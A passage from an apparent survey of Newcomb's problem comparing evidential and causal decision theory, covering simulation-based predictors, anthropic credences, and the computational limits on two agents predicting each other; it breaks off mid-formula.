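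To compare the theories, Sjölander asks what the average payoff would be if everyone were an evidentialist, and what it would be if everyone were a causalist. He assumes that the agents' relevant beliefs are correct. Let D be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing for a population of causalists than for a population of evidentialists. Then

average under EDT − average under CDT = D × 1,000,000 − 1,000

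The causalists do better only if D is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only facts that the change of theory does not affect, such as age and sex, D is zero and the causalists finish $1,000 ahead. If it also uses eye movements, body language or neural activity, which a person's decision theory might influence, D could be much larger. If D were 0.8, the evidentialists would finish $799,000 ahead.

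Sjölander adds that a theory requiring random choices might beat both. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely. Agents who take both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and collect an extra $490 on average. Nozick's rule against random choices excludes this.

Sjölander's comparison is a causal argument for teaching people EDT if the predictor can detect the difference. A causalist can accept it without giving up her theory, because it leaves CDT's advice about which boxes to take unchanged. Before the predictor examines her, she might take a pill that would turn her into an evidentialist, because of what the pill would cause. If the pill failed, she would still take both boxes after the examination.

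The model also treats agents as independent, so each forecast depends on the agent's own theory and background, but in Neal's impersonal version of the problem, the forecast depends on how other people choose. Converting the whole population to EDT before the predictor took its survey would fill every opaque box, while converting one person would almost certainly change nothing. The best theory for a policy-maker to teach may therefore differ from the best one for an individual to adopt.

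### Could taking one box cause the forecast?

Spohn's backward arrow does not represent backward causation, but Price and Liu (2018) argue in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* that actual backward causation is harder to rule out than causalists assume. Their example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. For months, a man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it.

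Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying "Click!", which makes the case a version of Newcomb's problem. Whatever is in the envelope, the man is tuppence better off if he says nothing. In 1954, Dummett called the connection between saying the word and what is in the envelope "quasi-causal", but by 1964 he was writing of backward causation. If saying "Click!" prevents people from having sent bills the day before, CDT recommends saying it. Likewise, if taking one box causes the predictor to have filled that box, CDT recommends one-boxing.

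A causalist who denies that this is causation faces what Price and Liu call Dummett's Dilemma. If she relies on an independent test, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, she must explain why a man who wants fewer bills should care whether his method passes it. If she says instead that a cause is whatever it makes sense to use as a means to an end, she has to know whether one-boxing is rational before she can say what it causes. She therefore cannot use CDT to work out whether one-boxing is rational.

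A two-boxer says that the one-boxer would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. This argument does not help the two-boxer, because the one-boxer can reply that if she had taken both, the predictor would have left the opaque box empty.

Price and Liu do not treat every correlation in this way. They argue that in the usual smoking case, people who quit to avoid cancer have the gene as often as smokers do. Those who quit lose a pleasure and gain nothing, so an evidentialist should accept the causalist's advice to smoke. The test is whether people who act on the correlation do better, and the causalist must be able to show, without assuming the causal facts in dispute, that they do not.

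By this test, Pollock's careful reasoners should take both boxes if the gene doesn't affect their conclusions and one box if it does. EDT recommends the same.

Price and Liu support their position with a comparison to chance. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis thought the chance of tails was still one half, but that a person who saw this should be confident of tails. Ned Hall preferred to say that the chance itself was unusual. They agreed about how to bet and disagreed only about what to call a chance. Price and Liu think a similar choice of words remains in Newcomb's problem. One can say that one-boxing causes the million, in which case CDT agrees with EDT, or that it does not, in which case the agent should follow EDT where the theories conflict. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Price recommends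 one box only in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and sides with causalists in more realistic ones.

That restriction seems wise because Dummett's conclusion depended on the missing bills having no ordinary explanation, whereas a gene, a brain scan or a survey of philosophy students would be an ordinary explanation for a predictor's success. A causalist can also appeal to better evidence than the order of events, such as the randomized trial in Neal's smoking story, which showed that smoking did not cause cancer.

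People who choose to abstain in that story do get less cancer, so Price and Liu's test seems to favor abstaining. They could ask why an experiment that forces people to smoke should guide a free choice. The causalist can answer that such an experiment separates the effects of smoking from the effects of whatever leads people to smoke. To reject this answer, an agent would have to treat abstaining today as a way of not having had a lesion that a doctor could have found years ago. Price and Liu's argument is most persuasive when nobody knows how the predictor works, and it weakens as the agent finds out.

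### When the past determines the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that each theory is right under different assumptions about how the agent's act comes about. He starts from a bet that Ahmed devised as a counterexample to CDT. The agent can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would keep it down.

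| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything she does. If she raises her arm, then keeping it down was not inevitable, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, then keeping it down was inevitable, and she wins $1. Keeping it down seems obviously right. But she cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT evaluates both acts using the same probability p that keeping it down was inevitable. On that calculation, raising her arm wins $10 if keeping it down was inevitable and loses $1 if it was not, while keeping it down wins $1 or loses $10. The expected value of raising her arm is then 11p − 1 dollars and that of keeping it down is 11p − 10, so standard CDT recommends raising it, and she loses a dollar.

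Kment's remedy is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not influence. He shows that this amounts to using EDT if those facts determine the act and CDT if they do not. An agent that is unsure whether they do should average the two assessments, weighting each by how likely it thinks that case is.

Suppose the weights are simply the agent's credences, and that it expects the predictor to be right 90% of the time in either case. Let c be its credence that facts outside its influence determine its act. One-boxing is $799,000 better on the first assumption and $1,000 worse on the second, so its overall advantage is

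c × 799,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000

This is positive whenever c is more than 1 in 800. Most people would probably give determinism at least that much credence, so Kment's rule would often lead to one-boxing. An agent certain that nothing outside its influence determined its act would still take both boxes. Kment's theory therefore doesn't consistently support either EDT or CDT, and he has to restrict the dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing.

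Pollock had also discussed agents whose choices are determined, but he concluded that they were not really choosing. Kment takes no position on whether such an agent is free. He claims only that determinism affects how the agent should evaluate its options.

A causalist could accept Kment's verdict on Ahmed's bet and still take both boxes from a fallible predictor. In the bet, the fact the agent holds fixed rules out one of her acts. The contents of the opaque box rule out neither act, since the predictor makes mistakes about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Kment would answer that the agent must consider everything its decision does not influence, including the whole state of the universe before the examination. The predictor's method therefore matters less for Kment than for Pollock. Under Kment's rule, two agents facing the same predictor with the same record could be required to choose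 differently, one taking one box and the other both, because they disagreed about whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

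## Predictors that simulate the agent

A causalist who rejects all of these arguments may still have a reason to take one box if the predictor works by simulating her. Suppose the predictor scans a person's brain, runs a copy of the person's mind on a computer, and places the copy in a simulated room with two simulated boxes. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the real opaque box. The original chooses afterward. Both believe that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but the copy is wrong. An agent that cannot tell which of the two it is might be the copy, whose choice causes the prediction in the ordinary way.

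Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, distinguish the simulation argument from other causal arguments for one-boxing. On Spohn's account, a single decision influences both the prediction and the act. In the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of them, depending on whether it is the simulated agent or the real one.

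### Why an accurate predictor might need a copy

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate of him, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. He would still have taken both boxes, however reliable the replica was, and it did not occur to him that he might be the replica. Neal finds it strange that several other philosophers also discussed simulation without noticing this possibility.

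The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended one-boxing without backward causation in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, by pointing out that the agent could be the predictor's simulation. Neal (2006) made the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He had first written it up about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected.

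Both argued that a nearly perfect predictor would have to run a copy of the agent. Aaronson imagines someone who counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", a string of childhood memories, and takes one box because the total is odd. A person could base the choice on any memory, so a predictor that always got the choice right could predict everything else about that person too. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the problems in computer science whose solution would solve every other problem in their class.

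Neal adds that some people's choices may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor cannot learn such things from records of other people. It would have to know the details of the person's brain and how those details work together, and Neal thinks it could use this knowledge only by simulating the person's thoughts and surroundings. He believes an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require such a simulation.

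Some commenters on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people could make it depend on any part they liked. But few people choose by counting letters, and a predictor can be wrong about one person in 10,000 and still be right 99.99% of the time. One of these commenters also pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person accepted it. The predictor might then be right about nearly everyone without simulating anybody, and people who took one box because they thought they might be copies would be mistaken. High accuracy is therefore evidence of simulation only if people's choices are hard to predict in a simpler way.

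### What each choice is worth

Neal assumes that the agent knows the predictor runs one copy, thinks it equally likely to be the copy or the original, and in either case wants the original to get as much money as possible. These are the original's winnings:

| | Agent is the original; copy takes one box | Agent is the original; copy takes both | Agent is the copy; original takes one box | Agent is the copy; original takes both |
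|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse in the last two columns. The gain from one-boxing depends on who the agent is but not on what the other one does, so the causal calculation is short:

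U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

For the evidential calculation, the copy and the original make the same choice with probability R. If they differ, the agent is equally likely to be either of them. The original then gets $1,001,000 if it was the copy that took one box, and nothing if it was the original. This gives

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × (1 − R) × 1,001,000

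V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + 0.5 × (1 − R) × 1,001,000

The difference is 999,000 × R. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking one box, but when R is close to 1, EDT's margin is about twice CDT's.

CDT counts only what this agent's choice causes. There are two agents in this position, and if both switch from two boxes to one, the original gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. EDT also counts the second agent's contribution, to the extent that the first agent's choice is evidence of it. If R were 0.5, the choice would provide no evidence about the other agent, and both theories would give a gain of $499,500.

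CDT does not require even odds. If s is the agent's credence that it is the copy, one-boxing is better when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which simplifies to s > 1/1,001. A causalist should therefore take one box if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the copy. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, she would need a credence above 1/11.

Simulation also undermines the two-boxer's argument that a friend who can see into the box would recommend taking both. Neal points out that the friend may not exist if the agent is the copy. He thinks a friend who exists and understands the situation will recommend taking only one box, presumably because the friend could be part of the simulation too.

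### How likely is the agent to be the copy?

If the predictor always runs exactly one copy of the agent, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the copy from the original, even odds of being the copy seem natural. Aaronson notes that the agent can't find out which it is by pinching itself, because the copy would do the same and feel the same.

The odds that the agent is a simulated copy are harder to settle if the predictor does not always run one. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that flips a fair coin. On tails it simulates the agent and follows the copy's choice, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. One rule, "halfing", keeps the probability of tails at one half, because the agent would face the boxes either way. It then divides that half equally between the copy and the original, so the agent's credence that it is the copy is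 1/4. The other rule, "thirding", gives equal credence to the agent's three possible positions: the original after heads, the original after tails, and the copy after tails. The agent's credence that it is the copy is then 1/3.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shows why both rules are hard to accept. You wake in a white room, knowing that an experimenter made a thousand copies of you if a coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. Many people insist that the probability of heads is still one half. Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. Anyone who said one half in the first case should be about 99.9% sure of tails on waking in a white room. People tend to find this as absurd as being almost sure of heads in the first case.

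The dispute affects Newcomb's problem only when the predictor is very poor, since 1/4 and 1/3 are both far above 1/1,001. If the predictor runs a copy with probability c and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is 0.5 + c/2. Halfing gives a credence of c/2 in being the copy, and CDT switches to one-boxing at an accuracy of about 0.501. Thirding gives c/(1 + c), and CDT switches at 0.5005, exactly where EDT does in the standard problem.

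The more simulations the predictor runs, the more likely the agent is to be in one of them. The online post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a version in which the agent can see into both boxes. If the predictor runs two simulations, the agent's credence that it is in one of them is 2/3 under either of the two main rules for such cases. The post concludes that even a causalist who sees the million should leave the $1,000 behind.

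### When the predictor runs several unreliable copies

A predictor that cannot measure the agent's brain exactly might simulate several copies of it, vary them at random to reflect what it does not know, and predict the choice that most of them make. The agent's best strategy may then be to randomize. Nozick's rule against randomizing would forbid this, but Neal sees no good reason for the rule.

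In Neal's example there are three copies, and they and the original each take one box with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that at least two copies take one box is

q = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³

and the original's average payoff is

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. The original and each copy then take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The extra $1,000 the original sometimes gets is worth about 17 cents on average. The million is lost only if at least two copies take both boxes, which costs about 8 cents on average. If the clear box held $100,000 instead, the best p would be about 0.983, and the gain over always taking one box would be about $843. With a single copy, there are no other copies to outvote it if it takes both boxes, so the best p is 1.

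An agent inside the problem can reach the same answer. It has a 1/4 chance of being the original. If it is a copy, its choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = −(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983. The agent would prefer both boxes if it expected the others to use a higher p, and one box if it expected them to use a slightly lower one. Neal therefore calls this p stable. He also concludes that we should not treat the original and its copies as one person who must make a single choice, since the original does best when their choices sometimes differ.

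The expression is also zero when p is about 0.00017, and below that value two-boxing looks better. A causalist who is nearly certain that the others will take both boxes will therefore do the same, and if they all reason this way, the original leaves with $1,000. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when an agent's copies are the only source of correlation, CDT with thirding always permits the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to cases where other parts of the world depend smoothly on the agent's policy without being exact copies. But CDT may also permit worse policies. An evidentialist who treats her choice of p as evidence of the others' p avoids this $1,000 outcome, so the two theories can still disagree when the predictor simulates the agent.

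### Is the copy conscious, and does it care?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences. An agent that knows it is conscious would then know it is the original. Neal says this agent should treat the zombie like a statistical predictor and take both boxes. The zombie would reason the same way and also take both, so the agent would find the opaque box empty, as most two-boxers do.

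Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. If the prediction will match whatever the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy of itself. This would make the argument apply to many more predictors, but two-boxers have always accepted that the prediction probably matches their choice, and they will want to know why that should make them doubt who they are. A detailed simulation gives them a reason that a questionnaire or a gene test doesn't, because the simulation would contain someone with their thoughts.

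The argument also requires the copy to care about the original's money. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, whose author arrived at the argument independently, says it may fail here. The predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so the copy can gain nothing for itself. Neal accepts that an agent with no concern for the original should decide as if it were the original, because if it is the copy, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends two, as usual.

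Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like me, would seem to have no reason to care about her own future. This argument may fail, since many people think they have a special connection to their future selves that they would not have to a duplicate. But the case for taking one box requires only slight concern for the original. An agent equally likely to be the copy or the original would have enough reason to take one box if, as the copy, it valued the original's dollars at more than a thousandth of its own. Neal also notes in an earlier paper that the problem disappears if the agent always planned to give the money to charity.

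### Can anyone copy a person?

If classical physics were true, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in a person's body without disturbing it and calculate what the person would do. Quantum physics rules this out through the *no-cloning theorem*, which says that no physical process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine turned a particle in the state "up" into two particles that were both up, and did the same for "down". Quantum processes are linear, so the machine would turn a particle in the combined state a × up + b × down into

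a × (up, up) + b × (down, down)

Two separate copies of the combined state would also include the terms (up, down) and (down, up), so the machine has failed to copy it.

Whether this prevents anyone from copying a mind depends on how much detail matters to thought. Aaronson describes how a single photon might nudge a few molecules near one of a neuron's sodium-ion channels. The channel might then open and make the neuron fire, which could eventually change a decision. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary molecular motion. Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question whether brains can be copied. He hopes they cannot, since that would spare us the puzzles about copies, but he does not count this as evidence.

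Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to create a conscious being very similar to a given person, although current technology is nowhere near it. But he expects that for some people, small errors in the copy would often make it choose differently. The predictor would also have to simulate the room and isolate the real room from the outside world.

R does not appear in CDT's causal calculation, so a causalist who cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy still has reason to take one box, even if the copy often chooses differently from the original. Poor copying is a bigger problem for the assumption that the predictor is nearly perfect.

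Whether the accuracy condition holds also depends on the source of the errors. In Neal's 2006 paper, a careless assistant sometimes puts the wrong amount in the box after an excellent simulation. These mistakes are equally likely for everybody, so no agent has reason to think the predictor is less accurate about it than about others. If the simulation instead tended to fail whenever someone thought of a particular argument, an agent that had just thought of that argument could no longer rely on R, and the condition would not hold.

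### Does this still count as Newcomb's problem?

In the standard problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but an agent that might be the predictor's simulated copy doesn't know this. Lewis's definition of the problem requires that the agent's present choice have no effect on whether it gets the million, but a simulated agent's choice does affect whether the original gets it.

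Neal is willing to accept either answer. If the case does not count as Newcomb's problem, he thinks Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. If it does count, CDT and EDT agree about it. Either way, he argues, evidentialists cannot support EDT by pointing to the strong appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is very accurate. Since he also favors two-boxing when predictors rely on statistics, he concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every case.

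This depends on his claim that only simulation can make a predictor nearly perfect. Most people who favor one box at high accuracy have probably never wondered whether they were simulations, so the causal argument may justify their choice without explaining why they find it attractive. An evidentialist can say that they were responding to the correlation. She can also point out that many people still favor one box at 90% accuracy, where the predictor might not need a copy of the agent.

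Some commenters on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* had a different worry, that an agent who reasons this way has abandoned CDT. One reply was that people often do not know exactly where they stand in a chain of events. For example, a woman may know that she is descended from someone famous but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and she can still use CDT to decide what to do. This reply seems right, because an agent can follow CDT even if it is unsure what its act influences.

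### Copying a computer program

If the agent is a program on an ordinary digital computer, the physical obstacles largely disappear. Such computers are designed to let their state be read and copied exactly, even though their components obey quantum physics. Neal describes a predictor that runs a copy of the program on a faster computer, in the same artificial environment, and sees what the copy chooses before the original is offered the boxes. The prediction is perfect as long as the program receives no outside input, such as live video.

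Randomizing may not help such a program. If it generates its random numbers by calculation, an exact copy in the same state will generate the same numbers, so three copies and the original would all make the same choice. They would need separate sources of randomness to benefit as in Neal's example.

The number of agents is also less clear. Neal asks whether two computers running the same program in identical environments produce two conscious beings or one. If two, he wonders whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If one, he wonders whether a barely visible difference in color between the environments would be enough to produce two. He leaves these questions open and does not assume that the right choice is the same for a program as for a person.

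With the payoffs above, however, taking one box is better on either answer, and only the size of the advantage changes. If there are two beings, each has an even chance of being the copy, so taking one box gains the original an expected $499,500. If there is only one, its decision both puts the million in the opaque box and gives up the $1,000, for a gain of $999,000.

The program's goals may matter more. A person's copy would inherit whatever concern the person has for others like her, but a programmer could leave this concern out of a program. The online discussion *Can you control the past* includes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. CDT would recommend that such a program take both boxes even if the program knew that the predictor was running a thousand copies of it.

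The predictor may not need to run a copy of the agent. If a program's only instruction is to take one box, anyone who reads the code can predict its choice. More complicated programs may also have features that reveal what they will do without being run in full. A program that knew the predictor worked this way would have no reason to think it was a simulation, however accurate the predictor was, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

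## Limits on two parties predicting each other

If an agent that is a program had the predictor's code and a fast enough computer, it could simulate the predictor and learn the forecast before choosing. The predictor would then have to simulate an agent that was simulating the predictor, and it is not obvious that either could finish.

### Scriven's unpredictable person

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some people would be unpredictable even to someone with perfect knowledge. He called a person "contrapredictive" if that person cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between his options. Such a person can defy a prediction he hears. Scriven claimed that keeping the prediction secret would not help, because if the person has all the predictor's information and enough time and computing power, he can repeat the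 predictor's reasoning, work out the prediction and do something else.

Scriven's proof supposes that the predictor's information is all true and implies that the person will turn his head left. The person draws the same conclusion from the same information, so he turns right instead. But true information cannot imply something false, so it cannot have implied that he would turn left. The same argument rules out a prediction that he will turn right, so the predictor cannot make a forecast. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven wrote. He did not think this refuted determinism, since someone could still explain the choice afterward. He also wrote that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way.

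However many times the predictor reverses its forecast, the person can repeat the whole calculation and do the opposite of what it finally predicts.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) identifies a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough computing power to finish its calculation, and the person can be sure of defying the forecast only if he finishes his. Each calculation has to cover the other, so the more one side calculates, the more the other must too. Scriven assumed that both sides could have enough computing power to finish in the same case. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

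It is easy to assume by accident that a person and a predictor can both finish predicting each other. For any given person, a predictor could have enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor, a person could too. It doesn't follow that both can finish against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

### Counting the steps

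Suppose the agent and the predictor are both programs. Each can run the other at a cost of one step per simulated step, plus 10 steps to start up and act on the result. If each must run the other in full before it answers, the agent's total number of steps, a, and the predictor's, p, must satisfy

a = p + 10

p = a + 10

Together these give a = a + 20, which no finite number satisfies. The agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

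A limit on either side ends the regress. Suppose the agent stops simulating the predictor after 1,000 steps and takes one box if it has not seen a forecast by then. The agent always finishes within 1,010 steps, so a predictor with no limit can simulate it to the end and correctly forecast one-boxing after 1,020 steps. The agent sees only the first 1,000 of those steps, so it never learns the forecast. The table also covers predictors that have a limit and forecast two-boxing when they reach it.

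| Agent's limit on simulating | Predictor's limit on simulating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither ever answers |
| 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | The agent gives up and takes one box, and the predictor foresees this |
| 5,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The predictor gives up and forecasts two-boxing, and the agent learns this before it chooses |
| 1,000 steps | 1,005 steps | Both give up, the agent takes one box and the forecast is wrong |

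No pair of limits lets both parties finish, because both equations would then have to be true at once. The Compatibility Premise is therefore false here. The party with the higher limit predicts the other if its limit is higher by at least the 10 extra steps.

Scriven could reply that the person has no deadline and can calculate for as long as the predictor does. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor might have no deadline either. If one of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes. They would grant the person any finite amount of calculation, but not an endless amount.

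Memory sets a similar limit. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot store a fully detailed model of that world. If the world includes a predictor that holds a complete record of the agent's memory, the agent has no room for an equally complete record of the predictor's memory. It may still have room for the predictor's code, which can be much shorter than such a record.

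These limits apply when one party tries to run or record the other in full. Programs that search for proofs about each other can sometimes avoid the loop in which each runs the other.

### Computing the forecast and doing the opposite

If a predictor always answers within a fixed number of steps, a programmer can write an agent that defeats it. The agent runs the predictor on the agent's own program, then takes both boxes if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and one box if it forecasts two-boxing. This *diagonal* construction requires a program that can refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version of the result for physical experiments. For any deterministic predictor with a time limit, there is an experiment that runs the predictor on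 the experiment's own description and produces the opposite of the predicted outcome.

If the predictor needs at most 1,000 steps, the diagonal agent needs about 1,010. A different predictor with 5,000 steps available could run this agent to the end and predict its choice correctly. A programmer could then write another agent to defeat that predictor too. Lewis and Richardson agreed with Scriven that for any predictor there is someone it cannot predict, but they denied that there is someone whom no predictor can predict.

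The same construction appears in the halting problem, the problem of finding a method that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer were "stops" and would stop if the answer were "never stops". The method is wrong about this program either way, so no such method exists. *Physical unknowables* extends the argument to show that no method can forecast the behavior of every deterministic system capable of general computation.

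The predictor in Newcomb's problem has an easier task because the agent must eventually choose. If a deterministic agent is certain to stop, the predictor can run it until it stops, as long as the agent is not waiting for the predictor.

The agent and the predictor can also escape the loop if each occasionally, at random, answers without simulating the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses programs that do this. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might take one box immediately with probability 0.01, and otherwise run the predictor and act as it forecasts. The predictor might forecast one-boxing immediately with probability 0.01, and otherwise run the agent and forecast what it does. The chain then stops after an average of 99 simulations. It always ends with an answer of one box, so the agent takes one box and the forecast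 is correct.

If the agent instead does the opposite of the simulated forecast, the chain still ends, but the predictor does no better than a coin toss. Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box and y the probability that the predictor forecasts it. Then

y = 0.01 + 0.99 × x

x = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − y)

The solution is x ≈ 0.500 and y ≈ 0.505. Because the real agent and the real predictor make separate random draws, the forecast is right about half the time.

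*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) reaches a similar result using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. One program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the oracle can be consistent only if it answers yes or no with equal probability, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle is then right about the probability but cannot predict the output.

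Wolpert proved that two devices cannot each be guaranteed to infer the other's conclusions, however powerful their computers are, provided that setting up one leaves every setup of the other possible. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example in which Bob is asked whether Alice is about to answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is about to answer no. If Bob says yes and is right, Alice says yes. If she is also right, Bob says no, which is a contradiction. Starting with Bob saying no also leads to a contradiction. But one device may still be able to infer the other's conclusions, and Newcomb's problem requires only a predictor that is usually right about the agent.

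### Keeping the forecast from the agent

Most agents in Newcomb's problem want money and do not care whether they prove the predictor wrong, but learning the forecast could still lead them to make it false. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes if the agent knows what is in the opaque one, so if an agent following either theory learned the forecast before choosing, only a forecast of two-boxing could come true. The accuracy condition would fail, as it did for the philosophy student who knew what Cassandra had asked her.

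The predictor must therefore hide the forecast until the agent has chosen. Aaronson notes that it could still prove afterward that it had known the choice, by sealing the forecast in an envelope or by sending it encrypted and withholding the key. The opaque box serves the same purpose as the envelope. But hiding the forecast does not stop Scriven's contrapredictive person, who works it out for himself. To prevent this, the predictor must have data the agent lacks, or the agent must be unable to finish the calculation in time.

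If the predictor has all the relevant data, it may need only slightly more computing power than the agent. Aaronson's example is a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps, where n is the size of the input. A predictor with this advantage could forecast the choice of even an agent that tries to defy predictions, as long as the agent could not learn the forecast.

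If both boxes are transparent, hiding the forecast is impossible. An agent that can see whether the million is there can follow any of four rules:

| If the agent sees the million | If the agent sees an empty box | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | One-boxing only |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing only |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
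| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

Neal uses the last two rules to argue that the transparent version is not entirely coherent. The predictor cannot be wrong about an agent that follows the third rule and cannot be right about one that follows the fourth. Unlike in the standard problem, the forecast also influences the choice, because the agent can see its result.

The fourth rule is Scriven's strategy. An agent that sees an empty box and takes it alone gives up $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong, so it must value that more than the money. The predictor could also avoid the difficulty by forecasting only what the agent would do if it saw the million, and filling the box only if it predicts that the agent would take one box. An agent that followed the fourth rule would then find the box empty, take it alone and leave with nothing.

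### Nozick's rule against coin tosses

An agent that cannot work out the forecast can still defeat the predictor by choosing at random. Scriven noted that a predictor that cannot foresee the outcome of a random choice among n options will be right only one time in n. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between one box and two, the predictor is right half the time, which is below the accuracy of 0.5005 at which EDT starts to favor one-boxing.

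Nozick's rule makes it unprofitable to escape prediction by tossing a coin. If the predictor expects a coin toss, it leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $500 on average, less than the $1,000 it would get by predictably taking both boxes. Without the rule, agents that toss a coin could expect $500,500 if the predictor filled the opaque box half the time. The rule does not cover the diagonal agent, which uses no randomness.

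Neal objects to the rule against random choices because people often randomize in games, and he compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. He would consider allowing random choices and weakening the accuracy condition, so that the agent need only expect the predictor to be right with probability R overall, not for each act separately. In his earlier lottery example, an agent that takes one box with probability 0.8 meets the weaker condition, because it expects the forecast to be right 80% of the time. But the agent also knows that its opaque box is full, so EDT and CDT agree in this case.

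Neal also mentions an alternative rule of Aaronson's that does separate them. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box with probability p, it fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected payoff is then

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

EDT recommends setting p, the probability of taking only the opaque box, to 1 because a higher p is evidence that the box is full, while CDT recommends 0 because the agent's choice cannot affect whether the box is full. The predictor's accuracy is p² + (1 − p)², which falls to 0.5 for an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin.

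### One game or two?

Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Newcomb's problem combines two games that nobody can play at once. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take one box and asked, "why fight a God-like being?"

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. In Fearful's game, the predictor determines how likely each forecast is given each choice, and the agent determines how likely it is to make each choice. In Realist's game, the predictor determines how likely each forecast is, and the agent's choice is independent of the forecast:

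Fearful: Pr(choice and forecast) = Pr(forecast | choice) × Pr(choice)

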